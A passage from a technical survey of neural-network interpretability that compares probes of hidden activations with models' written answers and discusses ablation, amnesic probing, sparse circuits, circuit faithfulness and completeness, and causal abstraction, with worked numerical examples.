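The researchers repeated this for about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the probe scored 40% higher in relative terms than the best output measure. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. But choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the samples whenever it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%.

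A constant bias in the output cannot explain this gap, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Asking the model to check an answer worked better than using the probability that the model would write that answer, so some of the signal reaches the output under a different prompt. Gekhman and colleagues measured the gap without intervening in the model, so their results do not show in which layer the rest is lost. The probe also had an advantage over the output scores because it was trained on labelled answers to similar questions.

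### Finding where the signal is lost

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found where information was lost by measuring the signal at several points. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe of the model's internal activations was right 89.8% of the time, even on logical structures absent from its training data.

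The model's hidden activations determine its margin, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and the model answers yes whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions, and its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Subtracting one fitted constant from the margin corrected the offset error described earlier and raised accuracy to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt centred the margin on zero and also raised accuracy to about 81%.

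| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

In the smallest model, most of the loss therefore occurred at the last step. The direction of the readout accounted for a smaller part, the difference between 0.887 and 0.964. In the two larger models, the margin contained almost all the information the probe could find. The largest model did worse than the middle one in its written answers, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no".

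The margin can also be reversed, which no change of threshold can fix. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC as low as 0.03. They also tested the smallest model on following directions through a grid. On longer paths, the margin reached an AUC of only 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was little information for either to recover.

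*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines only trials in which a model chose the wrong candidate. In one task with competing variables, a linear probe still decoded the right answer from the final layer in 73.9% of these trials, compared with about 2% by chance. The final layer feeds directly into the readout, so the earlier layers had not lost the information.

Vision-language models can lose information much earlier. These models pass an image through a vision encoder, convert the result with a projector, and give it to a language model that writes the answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared the written answers with a direct readout of the vision encoder on six visual tasks, such as judging depth or matching points between images. The readout did far better, and the written answers were often close to chance.

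Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the vision encoder, so the visual information had not faded along the way. Learned additions to the prompt helped only a little. When they trained the vision encoder, the projector and the language model separately, training the language model helped most. The multiple-choice answers also resembled those the models gave without seeing the image, which suggests that language habits compete with the visual information. The training experiment is good evidence that the language model can be taught to use the visual information, but weaker evidence that the whole fault lies there, because the language model usually has far more parameters to adjust than the other two parts.

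Liu et al. (2026, *Seeing but Not Believing*) used attention masking to highlight the relevant part of the image, which improved the accuracy of several families of vision-language models without additional training. This also suggests that the models had usable visual evidence but gave it too little weight.

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, studied counting in four such models, using pictures of one to nine objects. The smallest, InternVL2-1B, counted correctly in 24% to 40% of the pictures, depending on the dataset, and the best, Qwen3-VL-8B, in 67% to 92%. Most types of probe recovered the true count with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 80%. Probes for the true count peaked in earlier layers than probes for the model's own answer, and the two kinds used different directions. This pattern would fit a loss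 of information about the count in the later layers.

The researchers also shifted InternVL2-1B's activations along a direction from its own answer towards the correct one. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on one dataset, while shifts in random directions did not help. However, they used the known correct count to choose each direction, so the shift gave the model the answer. Later layers can therefore respond to such a direction, but the unaltered activations may not have contained a usable count.

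### What the probe may add

A strong probe can compute something that the network never does. In the ablation section's example, two units are each independently 0 or 1, and the target is 1 when exactly one of them is active. A linear probe fitted by least squares gives the same output for all four combinations, but a probe with a hidden layer can get every case right. If the rest of the network never combines the two units, only the probe computes the target.

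The same problem affects *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which measures how much a small added network improves the predictions that the model's readout makes from a layer. The paper attributes the improvement to information that is present in the layer but not yet in a form the readout can use. Some of the improvement may instead come from computation by the added network.

Restricting probes to weighted sums reduces the risk but does not remove it. The face classifier described at the beginning worked even on the activations of a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about faces. In the counting experiment, the objects had a fixed size and stood on a white background, so a probe might have relied on how much of the picture was coloured.

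Villuri and colleagues checked for shortcuts by removing the premises, without which nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows. A probe on the remaining activations still reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 for the full input, which means that many of the invalid conclusions were less plausible than the valid ones. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones but with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. The model had therefore computed something from the premises, but less than the overall score of 0.96 suggested.

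In another experiment, models wrote their own conclusions, and a probe predicted from the hidden activations which ones were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was 0.82, but predictions from ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.95. Many wrong answers were fragments, which anyone could spot without looking inside the model. A probe's success in such a setting is therefore poor evidence of hidden knowledge, although the activations may still have held information beyond these features.

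*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claims about cause and effect. The probe must recover the answer that the evidence supports and give the opposite answer when the text reverses the causal direction. Control probes, including one that uses a random direction, must stay at chance. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses questions with misleading wording to compare its probes with predictors that see only the text. These checks make it less likely that a probe relies on a shortcut, but a probe that passes them may still extract information that the network does not use.

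### Removing what a probe finds

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, directly tested whether AlexNet and three other image classifiers use the information that a probe can read from their units. For each class and layer, they divided the units into 16 equal groups, based on how much more the units responded to that class than to others and how active they were overall. They trained a linear probe on each group, then zeroed the group and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

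Probes worked best on groups of units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other things. Yet zeroing some of these groups had no effect on the network's recognition of the class. Zeroing the group that was both the most selective and the most active generally did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, it lowered the bookcase class by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes.

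The test may explain part of the mismatch. Hayne and colleagues measured the damage on images of the class in question. A unit that responds to everything except bookcases is nearly inactive on pictures of bookcases, so setting it to zero changes little. Its low activation may still help the network recognize a bookcase, so replacing it with an activation from another image would be a better test.

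In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers remove a property from the activations instead of removing units. They train a linear probe to detect the property, delete the direction it uses, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe does better than guessing. Then they run the rest of the network and compare the effect on its behaviour with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. In the language model BERT, how accurately a probe detected a property did not predict how much removing that property harmed the model's word predictions.

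The deletion has to be repeated because a single pass can leave much of the property behind. In the noise-cancelling pair h₁ = y + d and h₂ = d, the best probe uses the weights (1, −1) and recovers the target y exactly. Deleting that direction leaves both units equal to y/2 + d, which still has a correlation of 0.71 with y. A second deletion removes the rest of y but also all of d, so any change in the network's behaviour might come from losing d. Deleting the pattern (1, 0) instead would remove y in one step and leave d in the second unit.

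*Refit the Probe* (2026) found this problem in pretrained models, where the property survived the deletion. A small change in the output then shows only that the researchers deleted too few directions, not that the model can work without the property.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tests at successive stages of training whether steering a model towards the answer a probe decodes changes the model's output. It cautions that the probe's accuracy alone does not show how the model normally turns information into action.

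Activations can also affect the output when probes fail to decode the answer from them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments with function vectors, activations that represent a task and can be added to a model to make it perform that task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output even though a two-layer probe and two methods based on the model's own readout all failed to decode the answer.

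## Whether a small set of units can reproduce the function

A probe's success depends partly on its own weights, and the same problem can arise when researchers claim that a few units carry out a task. They can test the claim by keeping the units in the original network, refitting the readout, or building a new model. A set of units can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Keeping, refitting and rebuilding

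In a keep-only test, researchers ablate every unit outside the chosen set by fixing its output at a constant value, leave the weights unchanged and measure how much performance remains. If the network still performs well, it can do the task with the chosen units' signals and those constants.

In a less strict test, researchers record the chosen units' activations and fit new output weights to the target. If this succeeds, the units contain enough information for the task, but the original network may not use it.

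Researchers can also write a small model by hand, using what they have learned about the original. For example, they wrote a 22-neuron network for a task that a trained network performs with 432 parameters. If the handwritten model works, its description is a complete method for the task, though the trained network may use a different one.

Suppose a network has three hidden units, h₁ = y + d, h₂ = y − d and h₃ = d, where y is the target and d is an unrelated disturbance. Both y and d have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The output is h₁ − h₃, which equals y exactly, so h₂ has a weight of zero. The table gives the mean squared error for each pair of units, with the remaining unit set to its mean.

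| Units kept | Output with the old weights | Error | Output after refitting | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | y + d | 1 | ½h₁ + ½h₂ | 0 |
| h₁ and h₃ | y | 0 | h₁ − h₃ | 0 |
| h₂ and h₃ | −d | 2 | h₂ + h₃ | 0 |

The pair h₁ and h₂ fails the keep-only test completely, with an error of 1, the same as always answering 0. After refitting, however, it reproduces the target perfectly. Anyone who noticed that d enters these two units with opposite signs could choose the weights ½ and ½ without fitting. The resulting model would perform the task correctly but misdescribe this network, which ignores its second unit.

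Researchers usually report the result of a keep-only test as faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, C is the network with only the chosen set intact, M is the full network, and ∅ is the network with all the candidate units ablated. A score of 1 means the chosen set performs as well as the full network, and 0 means it performs no better than the network without any of the candidates. If m is the negative of the squared error, the three pairs score 0, 1 and −1.

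### Choosing the units

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 units from 1,000, so researchers can rarely try every set. They usually score the units one at a time and keep those with the highest scores. Ranking the three units above by the size of their correlation with the target selects h₁ and h₂, at 0.71 each, and leaves out h₃, at 0. That pair fails the keep-only test. Ranking by ablation effect selects the right pair, h₁ and h₃, because removing h₁ raises the error by 2, removing h₃ raises it by 1 and removing h₂ changes nothing. But this ranking can miss redundant units.

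Ablating every unit separately is slow in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. They run the network on two contrasting inputs and multiply the change in each unit's activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. In the repaired small network, the yes score minus the no score was h₁ + 3h₂ − h₃ − 3.5. Between the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 1), the three activations change by 2, 2 and −1, so their estimated effects are 2, 6 and 1. These add up to 9, exactly the change in the output from −3.5 to 5.5. In a deeper network, the gradient changes between the two inputs, so the result is an approximation.

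Scores for single units cannot show how well units perform in combination. If the third unit is changed to h₃ = y + e, where e is an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, it becomes the best single unit, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.71 for each of the others. Yet the best pair is h₁ and h₂, because their disturbances cancel and a refitted readout reaches a correlation of 1. With h₃ paired with either of them, the readout reaches only 0.91.

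A greedy search that adds one unit at a time would start with h₃, then add h₁ or h₂, and reach a perfect fit only after including all three units. Greedy removal would do better. Starting with all three, it could drop h₃ without worsening the fit and would then have to stop, leaving h₁ and h₂.

Sparse regression fits all the weights together but adds a penalty, usually proportional to the sum of their absolute values, that pushes many of them to exactly zero. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used such a penalty as one of several ways to choose units for a probe. The researchers also tried fitting a probe, keeping the units with the largest weights, and repeating this with fewer and fewer units. For small sets, they used an algorithm that can prove no other set of the same size fits the training data better.

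In learned pruning, each unit gets an adjustable switch, and training sets all the switches to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of units left on. The method can find units that work well together, but it also has more freedom to fit the test.

### Controls for a chosen set

The most basic test is to compare the chosen units with random sets of the same size. In the earlier layer of 100 weak units, each with a correlation of 0.3 and an independent error, any 20 units give a correlation of 0.82, so that score would not show that a particular 20 are special. The same is true of a perfect result after refitting in the three-unit table, since every pair gives one.

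A refitted readout can also learn the task itself, as the face classifier did on AlexNet's random weights. Researchers can check for this by refitting the readout on the same number of units from an untrained network. The chosen units' success is evidence about what the network learned in training only if they clearly outperform the untrained units.

Choosing units can also amount to learning the task, even if all the weights stay fixed. Thirty units give 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible sets. If each set answered 20 yes-or-no questions at random, about 1,000 sets would get all 20 right. Real sets overlap and their answers are not independent, but the search is large enough that researchers must test the chosen set on inputs not used in the search. Some of these inputs should be of a somewhat different kind, because a shortcut can work on every input that resembles the ones used in the search.

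### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues applied refitted readouts, called probes, to seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the probes to detect more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or whether a word is a verb, and limited each probe to a maximum of between 1 and 256 neurons. These properties are much narrower than a model's whole task of predicting text, so the results show how few neurons can signal a property, but not how many the model needs to use it.

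Some properties could be identified from a single neuron. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, one neuron was active on French text and nearly silent elsewhere. Zeroing it raised the loss on French text by 8%. Zeroing a similar neuron in the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, raised that loss by 0.2%. A single neuron was therefore enough to identify French in both models, but the larger model hardly depended on it.

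Detecting other properties required combining neurons. Three neurons in one early layer all responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, for the same reason that averaging reduces independent errors. This is an example of superposition in a real language model.

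A probe may need several neurons because its feature covers several categories, rather than because of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, so a probe for athletes may need several of them. A neuron's score also depends on the test data. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. Most of the rest was section headings, which were too rare in the comparison text to affect the score.

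### Arithmetic from many simple rules

Keep-only tests on arithmetic found larger sets. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ablated whole layers and attention heads to find the parts that matter. When they set everything else to its mean, these parts had an average faithfulness of 0.96 on new prompts, measured by the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit.

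They then ranked the neurons in the later feed-forward layers by how much the output changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from another prompt. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations. About 45% of the important neurons for one operation were not important for any other. The test used only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so it shows only how the model gets right answers.

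Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output weights raise the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to a particular range of one operand. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they raise it above the others, although no single rule identifies 158 as the answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one such rule. It accepted a match if the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped sufficiently with the prompts that the rule covers.

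To test the rules, Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on the prompts covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other prompts. In a second experiment, zeroing neurons whose rules applied to a given prompt did far more damage than zeroing the same number whose rules did not apply, so the damage depended on which neurons they zeroed.

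They also compared prompts the model gets right with prompts it gets wrong. The second group had slightly more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons contributed less in total to the right answer's logit. The model's mistakes therefore seem to come more from small contributions than from missing rules.

### Sparse sets in an ordinary language model

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged many researchers' assumption that individual neurons are too entangled to form small circuits. Because of this assumption, researchers often train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger number of features, few of which are active at once. For their work at Transluce, a research organisation, Arora, Wu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B without changing its training.

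The task was to choose the verb that agrees with its subject, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Neurons were ranked on 300 pairs of sentences, and the highest-ranked ones were tested on 40 new pairs. The measure was the right verb's logit minus the wrong verb's. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

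Two changes of method made the sets this small. The first was to measure the neurons' own activations, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used a feed-forward layer's outputs, where the output weights have already mixed the neurons together. The second was to change how neurons are ranked. The usual method averages gradients at several points between two activations. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that matches it on the given input, and reached the same faithfulness with fewer neurons. They used RelP only to rank the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

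Two hundred neurons are few enough for a person to inspect, and they are a tiny share of the model's more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons. But they did not do the task alone, because the attention layers kept running in full. The connections between the neurons were also much less sparse. When the researchers removed connections among the top 1,000 neurons as well, reaching a faithfulness of just over 80% took about 100,000 connections, too many for a person to inspect.

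In another example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The ranking selected 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of these groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name the capitals of other states. So these neurons influence the answer, but the researchers did not test whether the 23 could produce it with the other neurons ablated.

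### Sparsity built in by training

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code to be sparse from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

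They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used learned pruning to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) with everything else set to its mean. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss on code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

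The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. (A node here can be a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes.) It works in these steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects that a quotation has opened. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
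3. The same head copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where it raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. The unpruned model made this mistake. This successful prediction is better evidence for the circuit than its low loss, because pruning had not been fitted to such lists.

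Sparse models of this kind need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and making them sparser improves their circuits but worsens their predictions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as a challenge. Within that range, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually over the whole training distribution, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

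Researchers have not settled how much of this structure ordinary models share. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, state that ordinary transformers do not naturally provide interpretable units, and decompose the existing weights instead. A task can depend on few neurons even if each is hard to interpret and they have thousands of connections, so this claim does not necessarily conflict with the 200 neurons for verb agreement. Arora and colleagues found sparse sets of neurons in an ordinary model, while Gao and colleagues got sparse connections by training for them.

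### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 replication, trained similar models on short stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It also pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence beginning with a man's name and "when" after one beginning with a woman's name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

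Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". The two people always had different genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could get the right answer by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it was not relying on the second method. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders were the same.

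Some nodes also changed roles. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. Normalisation helped make such small circuits possible because, as in self-repair, it enlarges the remaining signals when most of the activity is removed. A few weak contributions can then look sufficient. Fixing the normalisation scale at its original value led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in a large model but worse in a smaller one.

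These experiments mostly set the activations of nodes outside the circuit to zero, because that gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their means, as Gao and colleagues had done. According to the replication, using means might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" would have had about 100 nodes. One reader suggested ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of always ablating all of them. A circuit that works only because the effects of removing those nodes happen to cancel would then fail.

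### Circuits with provable guarantees

Testing on samples can always miss an input on which the circuit fails. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) used neural network verification to rule this out for whole regions of inputs. A verifier calculates bounds on a network's output that hold for every input in a region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel.

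One method gives the same input to the full network and to a copy reduced to the circuit. A verifier then checks whether their outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ for any input in a given region. A greedy search starts with the full network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove that the outputs agree within δ.

The table compares this search with one that checked only sampled inputs. The parts were neurons for the handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other datasets. The third column gives the share of sampled circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. That share is 100% for the proven circuits.

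| Images | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held | Parts in proven circuit | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a second each. Adding one to three parts was enough for a guarantee, but getting it took much longer. The same approach can also prove that a circuit works for a range of replacement values in the ablated parts, which addresses the problem that zero and mean ablation may give different results. The guarantees cover only small regions around chosen images, and current verifiers cannot handle the largest models.

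The researchers also distinguish several meanings of a "minimal" circuit. Their example uses exclusive or, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Its inputs are six parts: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = (x₁ exclusive-or x₂), and v₆ = 0. The duplicates cancel, so the full network outputs x₂.

| Circuit | Can one part go? | Can several go together? | Is it the smallest? |
|---|---|---|---|
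| v₁, v₂, v₃ | No | Yes, v₂ and v₃ | No |
| v₂, v₄ | No | No | No |
| v₁ | No | No | Yes |

A search that stops when no single part can be removed may therefore return a circuit three times larger than necessary. This happens partly because adding v₂ to the working circuit v₁ breaks it. If adding parts can never break a working circuit, the greedy search always ends with one from which no group of parts can be removed. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds under certain conditions. One is that the circuit must work for every replacement value that the inputs under consideration could produce.

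Even then, another circuit may be smaller. To find out, the researchers look for groups of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one part. The size of the smallest set that includes a part from every group is a lower limit on circuit size. In some experiments, the greedy search found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no working circuit is smaller.

### When a small set is enough

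With a linear readout, ablating all but a small set of units removes the ablated units' contributions from the output. The small set is enough if those contributions are small or cancel one another. For example, if the units' contributions are uncorrelated and each has half the variance of the one before, the top five units account for 97% of the output's variance. If 100 units make uncorrelated contributions of equal variance, any five account for only 5%.

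A small set can also suffice if the units largely repeat one another. Among the weak units with an error correlation of 0.2, any 10 do almost as well as all 100. Many different sets would do equally well, so finding one does not identify the units the network relies on. With independent errors, each extra unit helps more, and 44 units are needed to reach a correlation of 0.90. Setting the other units to their means also shrinks the output, which can cause further errors unless a refit or a normalisation step restores its scale.

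Ranking units individually has limited use because the units work together. In the modular addition network, a good set would need units from several frequencies, with phases spread around each circle. The highest-ranked units could include many with nearly the same phase and leave out the ones that correct their errors.

The number of neurons needed depends on the task as much as on the network. Choosing between "have" and "has" requires only the sign of one difference, and about 200 neurons were enough. Arithmetic has up to 1,000 possible answers and took 3,200 neurons per operation, even though the measure allowed some loss. Far fewer units can be left out when the task requires fine distinctions. If 100 independent units contribute equally to an estimate, dropping two lowers its correlation with the full estimate to 0.99, which was too low in the earlier example to reliably find the second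 largest of ten numbers.

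## Testing an explanation by intervention

Pruning can leave a circuit that performs a task the network never learned, so a high score for a set of units does not show that they explain the network's behaviour. Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in biology, where many parts of an organism change during a process but only some produce the result.

### What belongs to a mechanism

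Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include the two cells, the transmitter molecules and the receptors. The activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. The organisation includes the spacing of the cells, which must be close enough for the molecules to diffuse across. A complete description specifies the activity that links each stage to the next, so A → B → C is incomplete if researchers cannot say what activity the second arrow stands for. By this standard, a list of units and their correlations with the target explains very little, because it includes entities but no activities.

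Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* proposed a test for which parts belong to a mechanism. As Craver, Glennan and Povich restate it in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, a part belongs if some change to the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and some change to the behaviour of the whole changes the part. Their main example is a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. Tapping the head makes a particular touch neuron fire. To test the other direction, researchers disable the neuron and see whether the worm still backs up, or stimulate it and see whether the worm moves without a tap.

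In the three-unit network from the previous section, the unit h₂ = y − d passes only half of this test. Inputs with a higher target y raise its activation, but its output weight is zero, so setting the activation to any value leaves the network's output unchanged.

In his book, Craver takes success in both directions as enough to include a part and failure in both as enough to exclude it, which doesn't settle whether this unit should be included. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that Craver also excludes parts that fail in only one direction. For example, blood flow in the brain regularly changes while people perform mental tasks, but he excludes these changes from the mechanism behind the performance. The unused unit is a by-product like these changes.

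Critics also objected that nobody can change the behaviour of a whole separately from its parts, because the parts' activities make up that behaviour. Craver and colleagues therefore revised the test. Researchers now start the process with its usual input, then measure both the part and the final output. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output. Baumgartner and Casini reply that "causally between" is unclear and that the revised experiments give no grounds for excluding any part. Both problems are smaller in an artificial network, where researchers can trace every path from input to output. The unused unit has no path to the output, so it does not lie between the input and the output.

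Intervention experiments can still miss units that matter. If two units both copy the target, either can compensate when the other is removed, so removing one at a time may not reveal that the network uses them. Mean ablation can also miss a unit that always outputs 1 and acts as an offset. This unit has no correlation with anything, yet setting it to zero changes every output. Replacing its value with its mean changes nothing, because the mean is also 1.

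The revised test also requires the part's activity to be of the same kind and in a similar range in all experiments. Overstimulation can kill the worm's touch neuron, but touching the worm with a hair does not, so the neuron's death is not part of how the worm responds to touch. An ablation that pushes a unit far outside its normal range can mislead in the same way.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

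Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, turned similar requirements into measurements. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model, works out who receives something in a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that mainly works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
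2. Other heads use this signal to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

They measured performance, F, as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. In a keep-only test of the circuit, they set all other attention heads to their mean activations on similar sentences with three unrelated names. If M is the full model and C is the circuit, the three criteria are:

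- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small. (The previous section defined faithfulness as a ratio, but it compares the same two things.)
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small. The circuit and the model must respond alike to the same damage.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there is some subset K of the other parts such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance a lot.

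The earlier network with two copies of the target, which works perfectly with either one, shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit that contains only the first unit. Zero ablation gives these accuracies:

| Removed | Proposed circuit | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| First unit | 50% | 100% |

The proposed circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because the full network can still rely on the second unit when the first is removed. A circuit with both units is faithful and complete. It is also minimal because, although removing either unit alone has no effect, removing both lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%.

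The GPT-2 circuit was fairly faithful, with a score of 3.10 compared with the full model's 3.56. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they could test completeness on only some of them. They found no large differences between the circuit and the model when they tested random subsets and whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the worst subsets, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full score, so the circuit was incomplete. It did better on minimality, where every head made a difference of at least 1% of the full score, though some made little more.

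A simpler circuit without the backup heads was also faithful, but it failed even the easier completeness tests. Faithfulness alone therefore could not have shown which circuit was the better explanation.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

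### Swapping values between inputs

The three criteria test whether a circuit contains the right parts, but not whether researchers have correctly described what each part computes. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed, tests the description. Researchers propose an algorithm and match each of its variables to one or more units in the network. They then run both on one input, but replace a variable's value, and the values of its matching units, with those from another input. If the description is right, the algorithm and the network should change their answers in the same way.

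Suppose a network computes exclusive or, so its answer is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1. Its hidden units are g₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and g₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is g₁ − 2g₂. Any output above ½ counts as the answer 1.

| Input | g₁ | g₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The proposed algorithm has two variables. "Either" is true if at least one input is 1, and "both" is true if both are. It answers 1 if "either" is true and "both" is false. Suppose g₁ represents "either", with any positive value meaning true, and g₂ represents "both" in the same way. One swap goes as follows:

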